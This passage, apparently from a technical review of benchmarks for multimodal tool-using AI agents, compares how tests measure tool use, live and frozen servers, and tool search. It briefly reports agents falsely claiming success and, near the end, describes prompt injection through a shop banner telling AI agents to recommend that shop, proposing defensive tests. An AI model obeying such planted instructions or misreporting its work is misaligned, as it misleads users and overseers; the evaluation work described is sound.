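Wei and colleagues also gave agents material from the human solutions. Correctly processed images raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 52.2% to 58.4%. Adding a description of each step raised it to 76.2%, which suggests that planning was a larger obstacle than producing the right crop. The team masked words related to the answer, but the descriptions could still have revealed some of the reasoning as well as the plan.

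### A protocol for measuring what tools contribute

A benchmark could combine these methods by running each model in four conditions:

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No tools, with an ordinary prompt and a similar token budget | The baseline |
| All tools | The overall effect of tools, compared with the baseline |
| All tools, but with irrelevant results of the same kind | Whether the agent uses what the tools return |
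| All tools except one group, such as search | What that group adds |

The benchmark should run each condition several times. For each task *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the share of runs solved with tools and *q*ᵢ the share solved without them. Then, averaging over tasks:

- corrected = mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)
- introduced = mean of *q*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)
- net gain = corrected − introduced = mean of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)

Here are four invented tasks for the shopping agent:

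| Task | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Corrected | Introduced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a clear label | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Find today's price | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0% | +80 |
| Guess a badly blurred brand | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Read a label that the text tool often misreads | 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% | −40 |
| **Average** | **62.5%** | **72.5%** | **26.25%** | **16.25%** | **+10** |

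Tools make no difference to the blurred brand, yet it adds equally to the corrections and the new errors. The last column avoids this problem and shows which tasks had better results with tools and which had worse. The benchmark should publish these differences for each type of task, along with the average. Tasks that are impossible without tools should stay in the test but have a separate total.

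For a sample of calls, the benchmark could also check whether the tool's result contained the information needed to answer, then replace that result with a different one and check whether the answer changed. A call that passes both checks is much better evidence of useful tool use than a correct final answer.

An evaluation should also report how efficiently the agent used its tools. Wei and colleagues subtract the number of calls a human needed from the number the agent made, then divide by the human's number plus one. If a person needs three calls and an agent makes 11, the agent's score is (11 − 3)/(3 + 1), or 2. Token counts would also be useful, since one call can return a short number and another a long web page.

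The test can detect a fairly large effect with a few hundred tasks. Suppose tools correct 10% of answers and introduce errors in 5%. With 400 tasks and one run per condition, the net gain would be 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of just under 4. Repeated runs would narrow the margin somewhat, but adding tasks would help more if the effect of tools varies widely from task to task.

Five runs in each of four conditions would mean 20 runs per task, or about $700 at Claude Fable 5.2's average cost on MKA. For expensive agents, a benchmark could run the first two conditions on every task and the other two only on a random sample.

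## What do live tool servers do to the task and to the score?

Comparing an agent's runs with and without tools works only if the tools behave the same way each time, but a live server can reply differently or fail from one run to the next. For agents that work with images, a picture that one server produces may also not reach the server that needs it.

### Getting an image from one server to another

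Suppose the shopping agent uses a browser server to take a screenshot of a retailer's page and a second server to read the price from the screenshot. MCP servers can't access each other's data, so the agent's software has to pass the screenshot between them, which it can do in three ways.

A browser server can send a screenshot as data in its reply. The usual encoding turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so a 600-kilobyte screenshot becomes 800,000 characters. The harness can show the model the screenshot, but the model can't type that many characters into its next call to send the screenshot to another tool. The harness therefore has to store the screenshot, give the model a short name for it, such as `image_3`, and insert the data when the model uses that name.

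A file path is much shorter, and it suits tools that save pictures locally, like the screenshot tool in MCPToolBench++. Fan and colleagues logged "No Such File or Directory" errors when agents tried to save screenshots to folders that didn't exist. Even when the save succeeds, a server on another machine can't open the file. If that server has its own file called `screenshot.png`, it may open the wrong picture without reporting an error.

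The third option is a web address, which works between machines. PayPal's invoice tool, for example, returns an address for downloading the invoice. But an address can expire or require a login, and the picture it points to can change. Some search tools in MCPToolBench++ failed because the address was invalid or the site asked the user to sign in again. If an address works without a login, anyone who has it can see the picture.

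In all these cases, the model can choose the right tools and still fail because of the software around it. A benchmark could detect this by comparing hashes of the file as sent and as received. If the hashes match and the price is still wrong, the error comes from the reading tool or the model.

### Why the same call can give different results

If a packet of oats costs £1.85 on Monday and £1.95 on Thursday, a stored answer of £1.85 is wrong by Thursday. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how often live results change. They repeated the tool calls from 246 recorded runs, this time without a model. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% gave an identical result. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different.

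The share of identical results was 90% for developer tools, 58% for financial data and 19% for science and health. Almost half the calls went to legal servers, so a different mix could give a quite different total. The 33% figure also overstates the problem for scoring, because a results page with a new advert counts as changed even if the price is the same.

Another 320 calls failed for reasons the team couldn't identify. The team could confirm that only 0.4% of calls were broken, but the figure would be 26% if all 320 failures were permanent. Testing can also cause failures. In an earlier run, nine of ten Wikipedia recordings failed because the team's simultaneous requests triggered the site's rate limit. A benchmark that tests many models at once could also trigger rate limits and lower all their scores.

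Over longer periods, services disappear. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 55.6% of the interfaces in ToolBench, an older benchmark, no longer work.

Differences between tool providers can also affect a ranking. On search tasks in MCPToolBench++, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 wrote calls that matched the reference about equally often (73% each), but 62% of Claude's calls produced the expected result, compared with 37% of Kimi's. Fan and colleagues note that Claude chose Google's search tool more often, and that this tool failed less often than its competitors. Choosing a reliable tool is a skill, but if Claude used Google only out of habit, a Google outage could have reversed the ranking.

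A server's owner can also rewrite a tool's description, which changes the model's input even though the tool works as before. In OSWorld-MCP, shuffling the descriptions changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 20.5% to 22.7%, although a gap that small could be due to chance. Saving the descriptions with the results would at least let researchers check whether they had changed.

### Ways to keep scores comparable

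Test makers have several remedies, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a frozen copy | Every agent gets the same pages and prices | The copy may have no reply to an unexpected call |
| Put a date in the question | The right answer stays the same | The agent needs a source that keeps old records |
| Grade soon after the run | The answer has little time to change | Someone has to find the right answer for every new run |
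| Repeat the query when grading | The scorer gets a current answer | A faulty query or tool gives the same wrong answer again |
| Score effects instead of answers | Changed prices or wording often don't matter | Someone has to decide in advance which effects count |

The question "What did these oats cost on 1 October 2026?" has a permanent answer, but it tests whether the agent can find old prices. The question can stay about today's price if the checker repeats the query, as TOBench's checkers do for live facts. However, if the agent misread the packet and searched for the wrong product, a checker that repeats the same search will confirm the mistake.

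Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of the ThinkingBox benchmark that reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them against the agent. This is fair when a server is down for the whole run, but it also excuses an agent that mistakenly gives up after one failure when a second try would have worked.

### DynamicMCPBench: scoring effects

DynamicMCPBench builds tasks by having a model pursue a goal on live servers. When the model succeeds, a second model turns the record of its run into a list of effects that any correct run should produce. One task is to compare the finances and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The agent has to retrieve ticker information, quarterly earnings, a year of prices and two kinds of financial statement. It can get the prices from either of two tools and do the steps in any order. Other tasks forbid certain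 actions, such as deleting a record.

In the main study, a program replays recorded replies to the agents in place of the live servers, so every model gets the same data. Extra calls do no harm, but a call that has no recorded reply returns an error. An agent that takes a completely new route therefore fails, even if the route would have worked on the live server.

Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers, counting a task as solved only if the model passed it in all three attempts. Qwen3.7-Max came first with 51.2%, followed by GLM-5.1 with 50.3%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate across all models fell from 39% on tasks that chained one or two tools to 13% on tasks that chained five or more. The study included small models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not their strongest ones, so it doesn't show what the best agents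 can do.

The scores are also probably too low, because the scorer often rejects good work. People made 975 judgements on the results of one model, Qwen3.6-35B. They confirmed 488 of the scorer's 514 passes but would also have passed 230 of its 461 failures, which would raise the success rate from 53% to 74%. The team checked only this model, so correcting the scores could change the ranking if the scorer wrongly fails some models more often than others.

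Some rejections may be due to wording. Although Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, the last checkpoint in the finance example requires the final message to contain certain words, including "Google" and "fundamentals". An agent that wrote "Alphabet" throughout could fail. Failures of this general kind, where values or evidence were missing, made up 49% of the total, though many were probably real omissions.

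### ThinkingBox: success 20 times in a row

ThinkingBox, from Microsoft and several universities, uses invented companies instead of live services. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. Someone who read only the conversation would think the agent had succeeded.

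The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each attempt starts with fresh MCP servers and the same records. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives details only when the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the correct final state, so it can catch missing, wrong or extra changes. In the quiet-room task, a model judge also checks whether the agent said the request depends on availability.

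In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran every model 20 times on each task. The last column below is calculated from their figures and Microsoft's.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

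Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average score, but Claude is much more consistent. It passed 241 tasks on every attempt, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. A company that can identify those kinds of task could give them to Claude with some confidence. GPT-5.4 passed 91% of tasks at least once, but that is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was right.

An agent that succeeds at a task 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. That standard is demanding, but a busy support desk may handle the same kind of request hundreds of times a week, so a 1% failure rate matters there.

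Some failures may not be the agent's fault, because the simulated customer sometimes introduces facts it shouldn't. An automatic check flagged 6.3% of the customer's replies, and human reviewers who looked at a sample of those flags confirmed about half. One misleading reply can spoil a record of 19 successes. The scorer can also pass agents that should fail, because on 477 tasks it doesn't check what the agent tells the user. An agent could process a refund correctly, tell the customer it had refused the refund, and still pass.

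GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, below the older GPT-5.4. The test limited each model response to 4,096 tokens and used medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered some models' scores.

The requests and checks in DynamicMCPBench and ThinkingBox are in text, and the agents don't have to look at images. Adding images to DynamicMCPBench would require a change to its replay method, which returns a recorded result when the agent's arguments are similar enough to the original ones. An agent that asked for a slightly wrong crop could receive the correct one. A cropping tool always gives the same output for the same input, so the benchmark could run that tool for real and replay only the services whose output changes.

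### Finding the right tool among hundreds

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions that one company, Zapier, has a catalogue of 30,000 tools. An agent needs a way to search a catalogue that large.

LiveMCPBench tests this with 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising today's news and saving it as a PDF. It has 70 servers with 527 tools. The agent writes a query and gets the five closest tools, and it can search again. The ranking uses *s*(server) and *s*(tool), which measure how similar the query is to the descriptions of the server and the tool:

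score = *s*(server) × *s*(tool) × max(*s*(server), *s*(tool))

A server that matches the query well can raise the score of a tool whose own description matches poorly. For example, a tool scores 0.32 when the server's similarity to the query is 0.8 and the tool's is 0.5, but only 0.216 when both are 0.6.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 78.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 solved 70.5% and GPT-5 solved 52.6%. Most of the 12 models scored between 30% and 50%. These are all 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell to 64.2% when the search returned only one tool at a time, but returning ten made no difference.

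Mo and colleagues sorted the failures of the two Claude models and attributed nearly half to the search for tools. In one case, the agent looked for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the search missed the right one, which was described as able to "extract audio tracks". The two models failed only 48 tasks between them, so the exact share is uncertain.

The scores also depend on the judge, a language model that reads the record of the agent's work and decides whether the agent completed the task. This method needs no stored answers, but the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, the main judge, matched human judgments only about 80% of the time. In 45% of the disagreements the team analysed, the agent had wrongly claimed success and the judge had accepted the claim. Using a different judge left the ranking almost unchanged but lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 44% to 32%.

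DynamicMCPBench gives further evidence that tool search is an obstacle. In its main study, agents received the tools they needed along with eight distractors. On 150 of the tasks, Kamiński and colleagues also made four models rely on a search that returned eight of 1,168 tools. The models' single-attempt scores fell from 37–54% to 21–31%. The search returned all the necessary tools for only 48% of the tasks.

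One of the models, MiniMax-M3, also ran with all 1,168 tool descriptions in its input. It scored 36%, compared with 44% when it got the right tools and 24% when it used the search. Missing tools therefore lowered the score more than a long list did. But the program searched only once, using the original request, and an agent that could rephrase its query might recover some of the loss.

### When an agent can click or call a tool

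In OSWorld-MCP, the agent has to decide whether to use a tool as well as find the right one, because it can also use the mouse and keyboard. At each step, it sees the screen and chooses to click, type or call a tool. To install an extension in a code editor, for example, it can click through at least four steps or make a single tool call.

Reviewers judged that the benchmark's 158 tools would make 250 of its 361 tasks more efficient. Jia and colleagues ran each agent with and without the tools and averaged three runs. The table shows results with a limit of 50 steps. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only the 250 tasks judged to benefit from tools.

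| Agent | Score without tools | Score with tools | Successes that used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2.5 (uses o3 and a second model) | 47.1% | 49.5% | 67% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 75% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 79% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 62% |

Gemini and o3 gained most, probably because they were poor at operating the screen directly. Tools also cut the average number of steps from 45 to 32 for o3 and from 25 to 20 for Claude, but raised it from 31 to 37 for Qwen2.5-VL.

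The size of the gains may partly reflect how the tools were made. The team had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and turned 72 working solutions into tools. Reviewers removed tools that were too specific to one task, but the rest probably still suit the benchmark better than an ordinary set of tools would.

Jia and colleagues' "tool invocation rate" counts a task only if the agent both used a tool and completed the task. They conclude that agents use tools too rarely, since the highest rate among the single models was 36.3%, for Claude. But Claude completed 43.3% of the tasks, so its rate couldn't have been higher than that. When it succeeded on a task where a tool would help, it had used one 83% of the time. This definition also helps explain why agents with higher rates had higher scores.

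The published rates don't show how often agents called tools on tasks they failed. Claude succeeded with a tool on 35.3% of the 250 tasks and without one on 7.1%. Depending on what it did in its failed runs, it could have used a tool on 35% to 93% of all the tasks. A more useful measure would count tool use in every run and report success separately.

### Realism or repeatability?

The best argument for live servers is that people will use agents with them. An agent that works well on a frozen copy may stop early when a page loads slowly or a shop changes its layout. Replaying recorded responses can also penalise the most capable agents, because they are the most likely to find routes that nobody recorded. Live tasks can also require facts too recent to be in a model's training data, such as today's price of oats.

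The best argument for frozen servers is that a ranking needs equal conditions. A two-point lead means little if one model ran during an outage. Testers can reduce this problem by running the models in the same hours, but they can't test a model released six months later on the same web. A test that issues refunds or changes bookings 20 times also needs records that testers can safely reset.

A model's score can differ between reports even when the test can be reset. Microsoft reports 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ThinkingBox, while Li and colleagues report 32.1%. Each model attempted the tasks more than 10,000 times, so random variation between attempts is very unlikely to explain the gap. The model service, the harness or the tasks probably changed.

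Frozen or resettable servers are better for ranking models, because variation on live servers would hide small differences between them. Testers could also run some of the same tasks on live servers to measure how much performance drops. Suppose two agents both solve 80% of tasks on the frozen copy, but one solves 75% live and the other 60%. Their frozen scores would be equal, but a shopper would be much better off with the first.

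## What do existing tests leave untested?

Designers choose the situations that agents face, whether a test uses live or frozen servers. They tend to choose situations with readable photos, tools that return truthful output, and mistakes that a reset can undo, but real requests are often messier. Some tests from the second half of 2026 come close to covering the six conditions below, though each test leaves something out.

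### Choosing a tool from the image alone

A user might photograph a piece of paper and type "Can you sort this out?" The agent needs a tool for rebooking parcels if the paper is a missed-delivery card, or a payment tool if it's a parking fine. With hundreds of tools available, the agent has to recognise the paper before it can search for the right tool.

Most tests leave out part of this problem. LiveMCPBench describes each job in text, and *TOBench* gives the agent only the servers relevant to each task.

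Apple's *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 258 scenarios on a simulated device with 511 tools. The agent finds tools by writing search queries, and a language model plays a user who sends three to six images during the conversation. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among 12 models, passing 48.8% and 48.1% of the scenarios. Newer models would probably do better.

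These scores are probably too low even for the models tested. On a sample of 100 runs, the benchmark's model judge passed 34, while the majority vote of human experts passed 44. The judge wrongly failed 12 of those 44 and wrongly passed 2 of the other 56. If the same error rates held for Claude, its true success rate would be about 65%.

The team kept only images that the task required. However, a model can still tell from the text which tool to use and need the image only for the arguments, such as the date and place on an event poster.

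*RaTA-Tool* (Mattioli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) isolates the choice of tool better. Its dataset has 920 tools, and the same text can appear with different images. A model infers the user's task and describes it, and a program picks the tool whose description is most similar. But the program never runs the tool, and the test queries with images involve only 20 tools. Each test item also counts only one tool as correct, although the team notes that several can suit a query.

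A better test would pair one vague request with ten photos that each need a different tool from a set of 500. An agent that ignored the photos would choose the same tool every time and get at most one in ten right. The test should record each stage separately. If the agent recognises the paper in the photo 90% of the time, its search then returns the right tool 80% of the time, and it picks that tool in 90% of those cases, it succeeds 65% of the time overall. Giving it a correct written description of the paper would raise this to 72%, so most of the remaining failures would come from the search.

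### When a photograph contradicts a tool

When an image and a tool disagree, an agent can't follow a fixed rule about which to believe. Suppose someone with a milk allergy photographs a chocolate bar and asks if it's safe to eat. The wrapper lists milk powder, but a product database returns a record with no milk in it, perhaps because the maker has changed the recipe. The agent should trust the wrapper and mention the conflict. But a shop's website is probably a better source for its opening hours than a year-old photo.

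The *ToolGate* experiment tested such a conflict directly, and a false detector message made a model doubt an object it could see. Liu and colleagues also examined errors that real tools made. When the model had the right answer and a tool then returned something false, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (14%). This is a rough estimate, because another vision model was used to label which replies were false, and its labels differed between two runs on 35% of the labelled calls.

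These experiments measure changes in the model's answer, so they don't show whether an agent would warn the user. In the detector experiment, the contradictory message was always false, so a model that ignored every tool would have done perfectly.

Other tests use conflicting text that doesn't come from a tool. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes several, including one in which a caption gives the wrong colour for a simple shape. *CAER* (2026) pairs each ordinary question with one that contains a false statement about the same image. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, answered about 70% of the ordinary questions correctly. In about half of the pairs, it answered the ordinary question correctly but failed the one with the false statement. In those cases, it could evidently extract the relevant detail from the image but didn't use it to correct the text.

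Looking at a photo again may not resolve a model's uncertainty about it. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) examined the visual details that models write down as they reason. In 42% of samples, a model's observations contradicted each other. The model usually relied on the later observation, although later observations were no more accurate than earlier ones. Pointing out the contradiction helped, even without revealing which observation was right.

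To test this condition, a benchmark could give each task in three versions:

| Version | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The photo and the tool agree | Use the information |
| They conflict, and the photo is more reliable | Trust the photo and mention the conflict |
| They conflict, and the tool is more reliable | Trust the tool and mention the conflict |

If the benchmark scored only which source the agent relied on, an agent that always relied on the tool's output would get two of every three versions right, and so would one that always relied on the photo. Both would score zero if the benchmark gave credit only for handling all three versions correctly.

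### When the agent should ask the user

Suppose an office manager photographs an empty printer cartridge and asks an agent to order another. Glare hides the last character of the model number, and two cartridges match the other characters. Enlarging the photo won't reveal the missing character, so the agent should ask the manager which cartridge to order.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), released in May and since revised, combines visual input with conversation. Its 1,590 tasks are based on 68 short first-person videos of shops, restaurants, kitchens, warehouses and homes. The tasks use 108 tools in total, with a different set for each setting.

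In one task, a shopper indicates a bottle of wine. If it costs more than $100, the agent should add the cheapest sweet wine from the same place to the shopper's cart. The agent has to identify the bottle in the video, look up its price and origin, find sweet wines from there and update the cart. Cart changes also require a user ID, which the agent may have to ask for.

Each task runs in three modes:

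- In easy mode, a simulated user reveals the request one step at a time.
- In hard mode, the user is also impatient, makes irrelevant remarks and may end the conversation if the agent's replies are too long.
- In static mode, the user provides everything at once and the agent can't ask questions.

The agent passes if it makes every tool call in the reference and leaves the database in the correct state. The table shows pass rates from the revised version for five of the eight models.

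| Model | Easy | Hard | Static | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 27.0% | 41.6% | 34.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 24.7% | 15.9% | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.0% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.3% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 24.8% | 17.2% | 8.3% | 16.8% |

The requirement to make every reference call lowers the scores. In static mode, Gemini left the database in the right state in 52.7% of tasks, but about a fifth of those failed because a reference call was missing. Some of these may have been lucky guesses and others valid shortcuts. The requirement can also be too lenient, because an agent can meet it by making a great many calls. Only about one in 12 of Gemini's calls matched a reference call.

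The simulated user seems fairly reliable. One model writes each reply, a second checks it and a third keeps track of the conversation. A model judge found no faulty user replies in 98% of conversations. Replacing the model behind the simulated user changed the agents' average scores by less than four points and did not change their ranking.

The gap between easy and static mode doesn't measure how well an agent asks questions. In easy mode, the user also breaks the task into steps and corrects mistakes, such as when the agent offers a bitter wine instead of a sweet one. This help may explain why Qwen3.6-Plus did three times as well in easy mode.

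More importantly, the agent doesn't have to notice when an image is too unclear to act on. The team chose videos whose objects have clear distinguishing features, and although some of the footage is shaky or blurred, the agent is supposed to find a clearer frame. It does have to ask for a user ID, but only because no video contains one.

Other tests cover parts of this skill. *MMPCBench* (2026) makes questions ambiguous by rewriting their text, for example so that "it" could refer to several objects in the image. The agents in *Fix Before Search* (2026) can rotate, brighten or sharpen a damaged image before searching. These edits can fix an upside-down photo, but they can't recover a character hidden by glare. MFCL Vision also alters its images, but it grades the answer, not the decision to ask.

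A direct test would use pairs of photos, one clear and one with a necessary detail hidden. The simulated user would know the detail and provide it if asked. A good agent would ask only about the second photo. An agent that asked about 90% of the unclear photos and 80% of the clear ones would rarely order the wrong cartridge, but would annoy users with unnecessary questions.

The right balance depends on the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, it should ask when:

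*p* × (cost of a mistake) > cost of asking

If a wrong cartridge costs £30 and answering a question costs the user the equivalent of 50p, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds about 1.7%. A benchmark could publish these costs with each task and score the agent on the total it incurs.

### Actions an agent can't undo

An agent asked to pay a handwritten invoice from a photo could misread £1,100 as £7,100 and send the wrong amount. Misread images also caused many of the AgentVista failures that Su and colleagues studied, but those errors led only to wrong answers.

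ThinkingBox's database check would catch a wrong payment, but its requests are in text. MM-ToolSandBox's judge fails any agent that causes side effects, and some scenarios require the agent to change or delete existing records. However, a pass rate gives a wrong deletion the same weight as a forgotten reminder.

The benchmark also gives partial credit for how closely the final records match the correct ones. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.865 on this measure but passed only 41.5% of scenarios. As with MKA's weighted credit, one serious mistake may lower an agent's score only slightly.

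EgoBench counts "risky operations", which are database changes beyond what the user asked for. But it assigns each failure to the first category that fits, and it checks for perception errors before risky operations. If an agent deletes the wrong item because it misread a label, the failure counts only as a perception error. The published breakdown therefore can't show how often misreadings led to harmful changes.

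Before an agent takes an action it can't undo, it should predict the effect, and afterwards it should check the result. Chen and colleagues examined whether 64 benchmarks for software agents, robots and related models test these two skills. Only five of them score predictions, and those five test models that make predictions without then choosing and carrying out an action.

Only three of the 64 benchmarks explicitly score the agent's judgement of whether its action succeeded. Checks by the benchmark's own scorer don't count, since the agent doesn't make them. Two of the three test agents that control robots, and the third, AgentStudio, tests software agents. Chen and colleagues selected the 64 benchmarks themselves, so the proportions may be different across the field.

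Some robot tests, such as Safety-Gymnasium, already score task completion and safety violations separately. A test of payments could do the same. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 payments correctly and sends four to the wrong account, while agent B completes 80 and stops to ask for help with the rest. If one wrong payment cancels out the value of *c* correct ones, A scores 90 − 4*c* and B scores 80. B is better if *c* is above 2.5, as it surely would be for large payments.

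The test would need images that are easy to misread, a simulated bank and a record of whether the agent checked the amount before paying. It would also need many tasks, because an agent with no wrong payments in 100 tasks could still plausibly have an error rate of 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the agent would need to complete about 300 tasks without a wrong payment (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

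### Remembering many images

Suppose a letting agency asks an AI agent to find new damage in a flat by comparing 40 photos from before a tenancy with 40 from after it. The agent might notice a stain in photo 63 and need to check whether the same stain appears in photo 7. It had no reason to write the stain down when it first saw photo 7.

Eighty pictures the size of the shelf photo in the first section would use about 311,000 visual tokens on current Claude models, so a harness may drop or summarise some of them.

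Ma and colleagues found that success rates were nearly 20 points lower when the user sent all the images at the start than when the images arrived during the conversation. They attribute this to the difficulty of referring back to an image after dozens of tool calls. This is plausible, but the two groups contain different scenarios, so the first group may be harder for other reasons. No scenario has more than six images.

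*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness designed for longer visual memory and tests it mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. The harness saves every frame in its original form, and the model can retrieve any earlier frame, enlarge part of it or compare several frames. In one game, after the board reset, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map.

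ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a first-time human player needs, and gives later levels more weight. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.68 with the official harness and 100 with VISTA. It finished every game with 57% fewer actions than people.

Visual memory doesn't account for the whole increase, because the VISTA run also used a higher reasoning effort and different limits on actions and time. Han and colleagues separated some of these effects by adding features one at a time for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each row in the table adds one feature to the setup in the row above.

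| Harness | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, with the game as text | 13.33 | |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 | +33.99 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 | +4.34 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 | +14.16 |
| Written notes | 70.05 | +4.23 |
| Visual memory and inspection | 94.10 | +24.05 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 | +4.90 |

Visual memory and inspection together added 24 points. Inspection includes enlarging part of a frame, which can help even when there is nothing to remember. On 39 visual puzzles with a single image each, VISTA raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from seeing the frames more clearly rather than from memory.

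A feature's effect also depends on the rest of the harness. Replacing text with images raised the basic harness's score by 34 points. When the team replaced the images with text in the complete harness, the score stayed about the same, but the model used more than twice as many tokens. Adding the features in a different order could therefore give quite different figures for each one.

(The models came out after the public games, so some of the games may have been in their training data. The private ARC-AGI-3 games would provide a stronger test.)

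### Keeping images out of the way

*MM-ContextFold* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 runs by agents that search for information about an image. The agents mostly took new details from the image in the first few steps and then worked from their own written notes.

The team reran a subset of these tasks with the image removed at different points. Removing it from the first step lowered accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and removing it from the second lowered it by 3.9. By the fourth step the loss was close to zero, and from the sixth step onwards accuracy rose by one or two points, apparently because an image can distract an agent that has finished with it.

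The right moment to remove the image varies by task, so Tian and colleagues let the agent decide. Its main conversation contains only text. When it needs to look at images, it opens a side conversation, loads them there and brings back a written summary. The harness then discards the side conversation but keeps the original images, so the agent can load them again.

Across seven benchmarks and five models, this approach averaged 59.2% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for a standard agent that keeps everything in one conversation. The longest input to the model was also 27.5% shorter on average.

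VISTA and MM-ContextFold both store original images outside the model's input and let the model retrieve them, so neither relies on a summary written before the agent knows what matters. But the search benchmarks don't test memory for large collections of images. Tian and colleagues report MMSearch-Plus results by number of images, and only 35 of the 311 questions have three or more. Accuracy with MM-ContextFold was 38.1% on questions with one image and 27.6% on those with three or more.

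A test based on the flat inspection could use 5, 20 or 80 photos and vary how many steps pass before the agent needs an earlier photo. It could run the same model three ways, with all the images in its input, with only written notes, and with a store of images it can retrieve. The questions should concern details that seemed unimportant when the agent first saw them, because an agent can easily write down a detail it knows it will need.

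### Why a score belongs to the model and the harness

Claude Opus 5.0 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 27 points with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, but by only one point with VISTA. The gap shrank partly because both VISTA scores were close to the maximum. Still, a buyer who saw only the official result would underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, while the VISTA result alone would lead them to expect too much from either model without a similar harness.

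The model still matters because a harness can only bring out abilities that the model has. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 66.93 with the same VISTA design. A benchmark could test several models in several harnesses and publish the score for every combination. If one model led in every harness, that would be good evidence about the model itself. If the order changed, the benchmark should report the best combination and its cost instead of naming a best model.

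For tasks with many images, the report should at least state how many images the harness keeps, whether it shrinks them, and whether the model can retrieve the originals. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it overlooked a stain in a photo or because the harness had deleted the photo.

### Hostile instructions in images and tool replies

An agent comparing products opens a shop's page, where a banner image tells AI agents to recommend that shop. The user didn't ask for this, so the agent should treat the banner as part of the page and continue with the comparison.

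Security tests of tool-using agents generally place unwanted instructions in material the agent reads during an ordinary task. They measure how often the agent follows those instructions and whether it still completes the user's task. Some also check whether the agent reveals private information or takes an action the user didn't authorise.

The multimodal benchmarks described so far mostly don't test whether an agent resists instructions meant to manipulate it. The false detector message in *ToolGate* was misleading information, not an instruction. MM-ToolSandBox restricts the code that agents can run, which protects the test computer but doesn't test whether the agent resists manipulation. EgoBench checks that the agent's misleading suggestions don't sway its simulated user, but not whether the agent itself can be manipulated.

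A multimodal security test could run each task twice, once with ordinary content and once with a harmless planted instruction, such as one to add a particular word to the answer. It should report results separately for instructions in text and in images, because a defence that checks only text may miss words in a picture. It should also report how much the planted instruction lowers task success, since an agent can ignore the instruction and still do worse on the task.

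The test also needs images with legitimate instructions. If a user sends a photo of a form and asks the agent to fill it in, the agent should follow a printed note to write dates with the day first. An agent that ignored every instruction in an image would appear perfectly secure, but it would fill in the form incorrectly.
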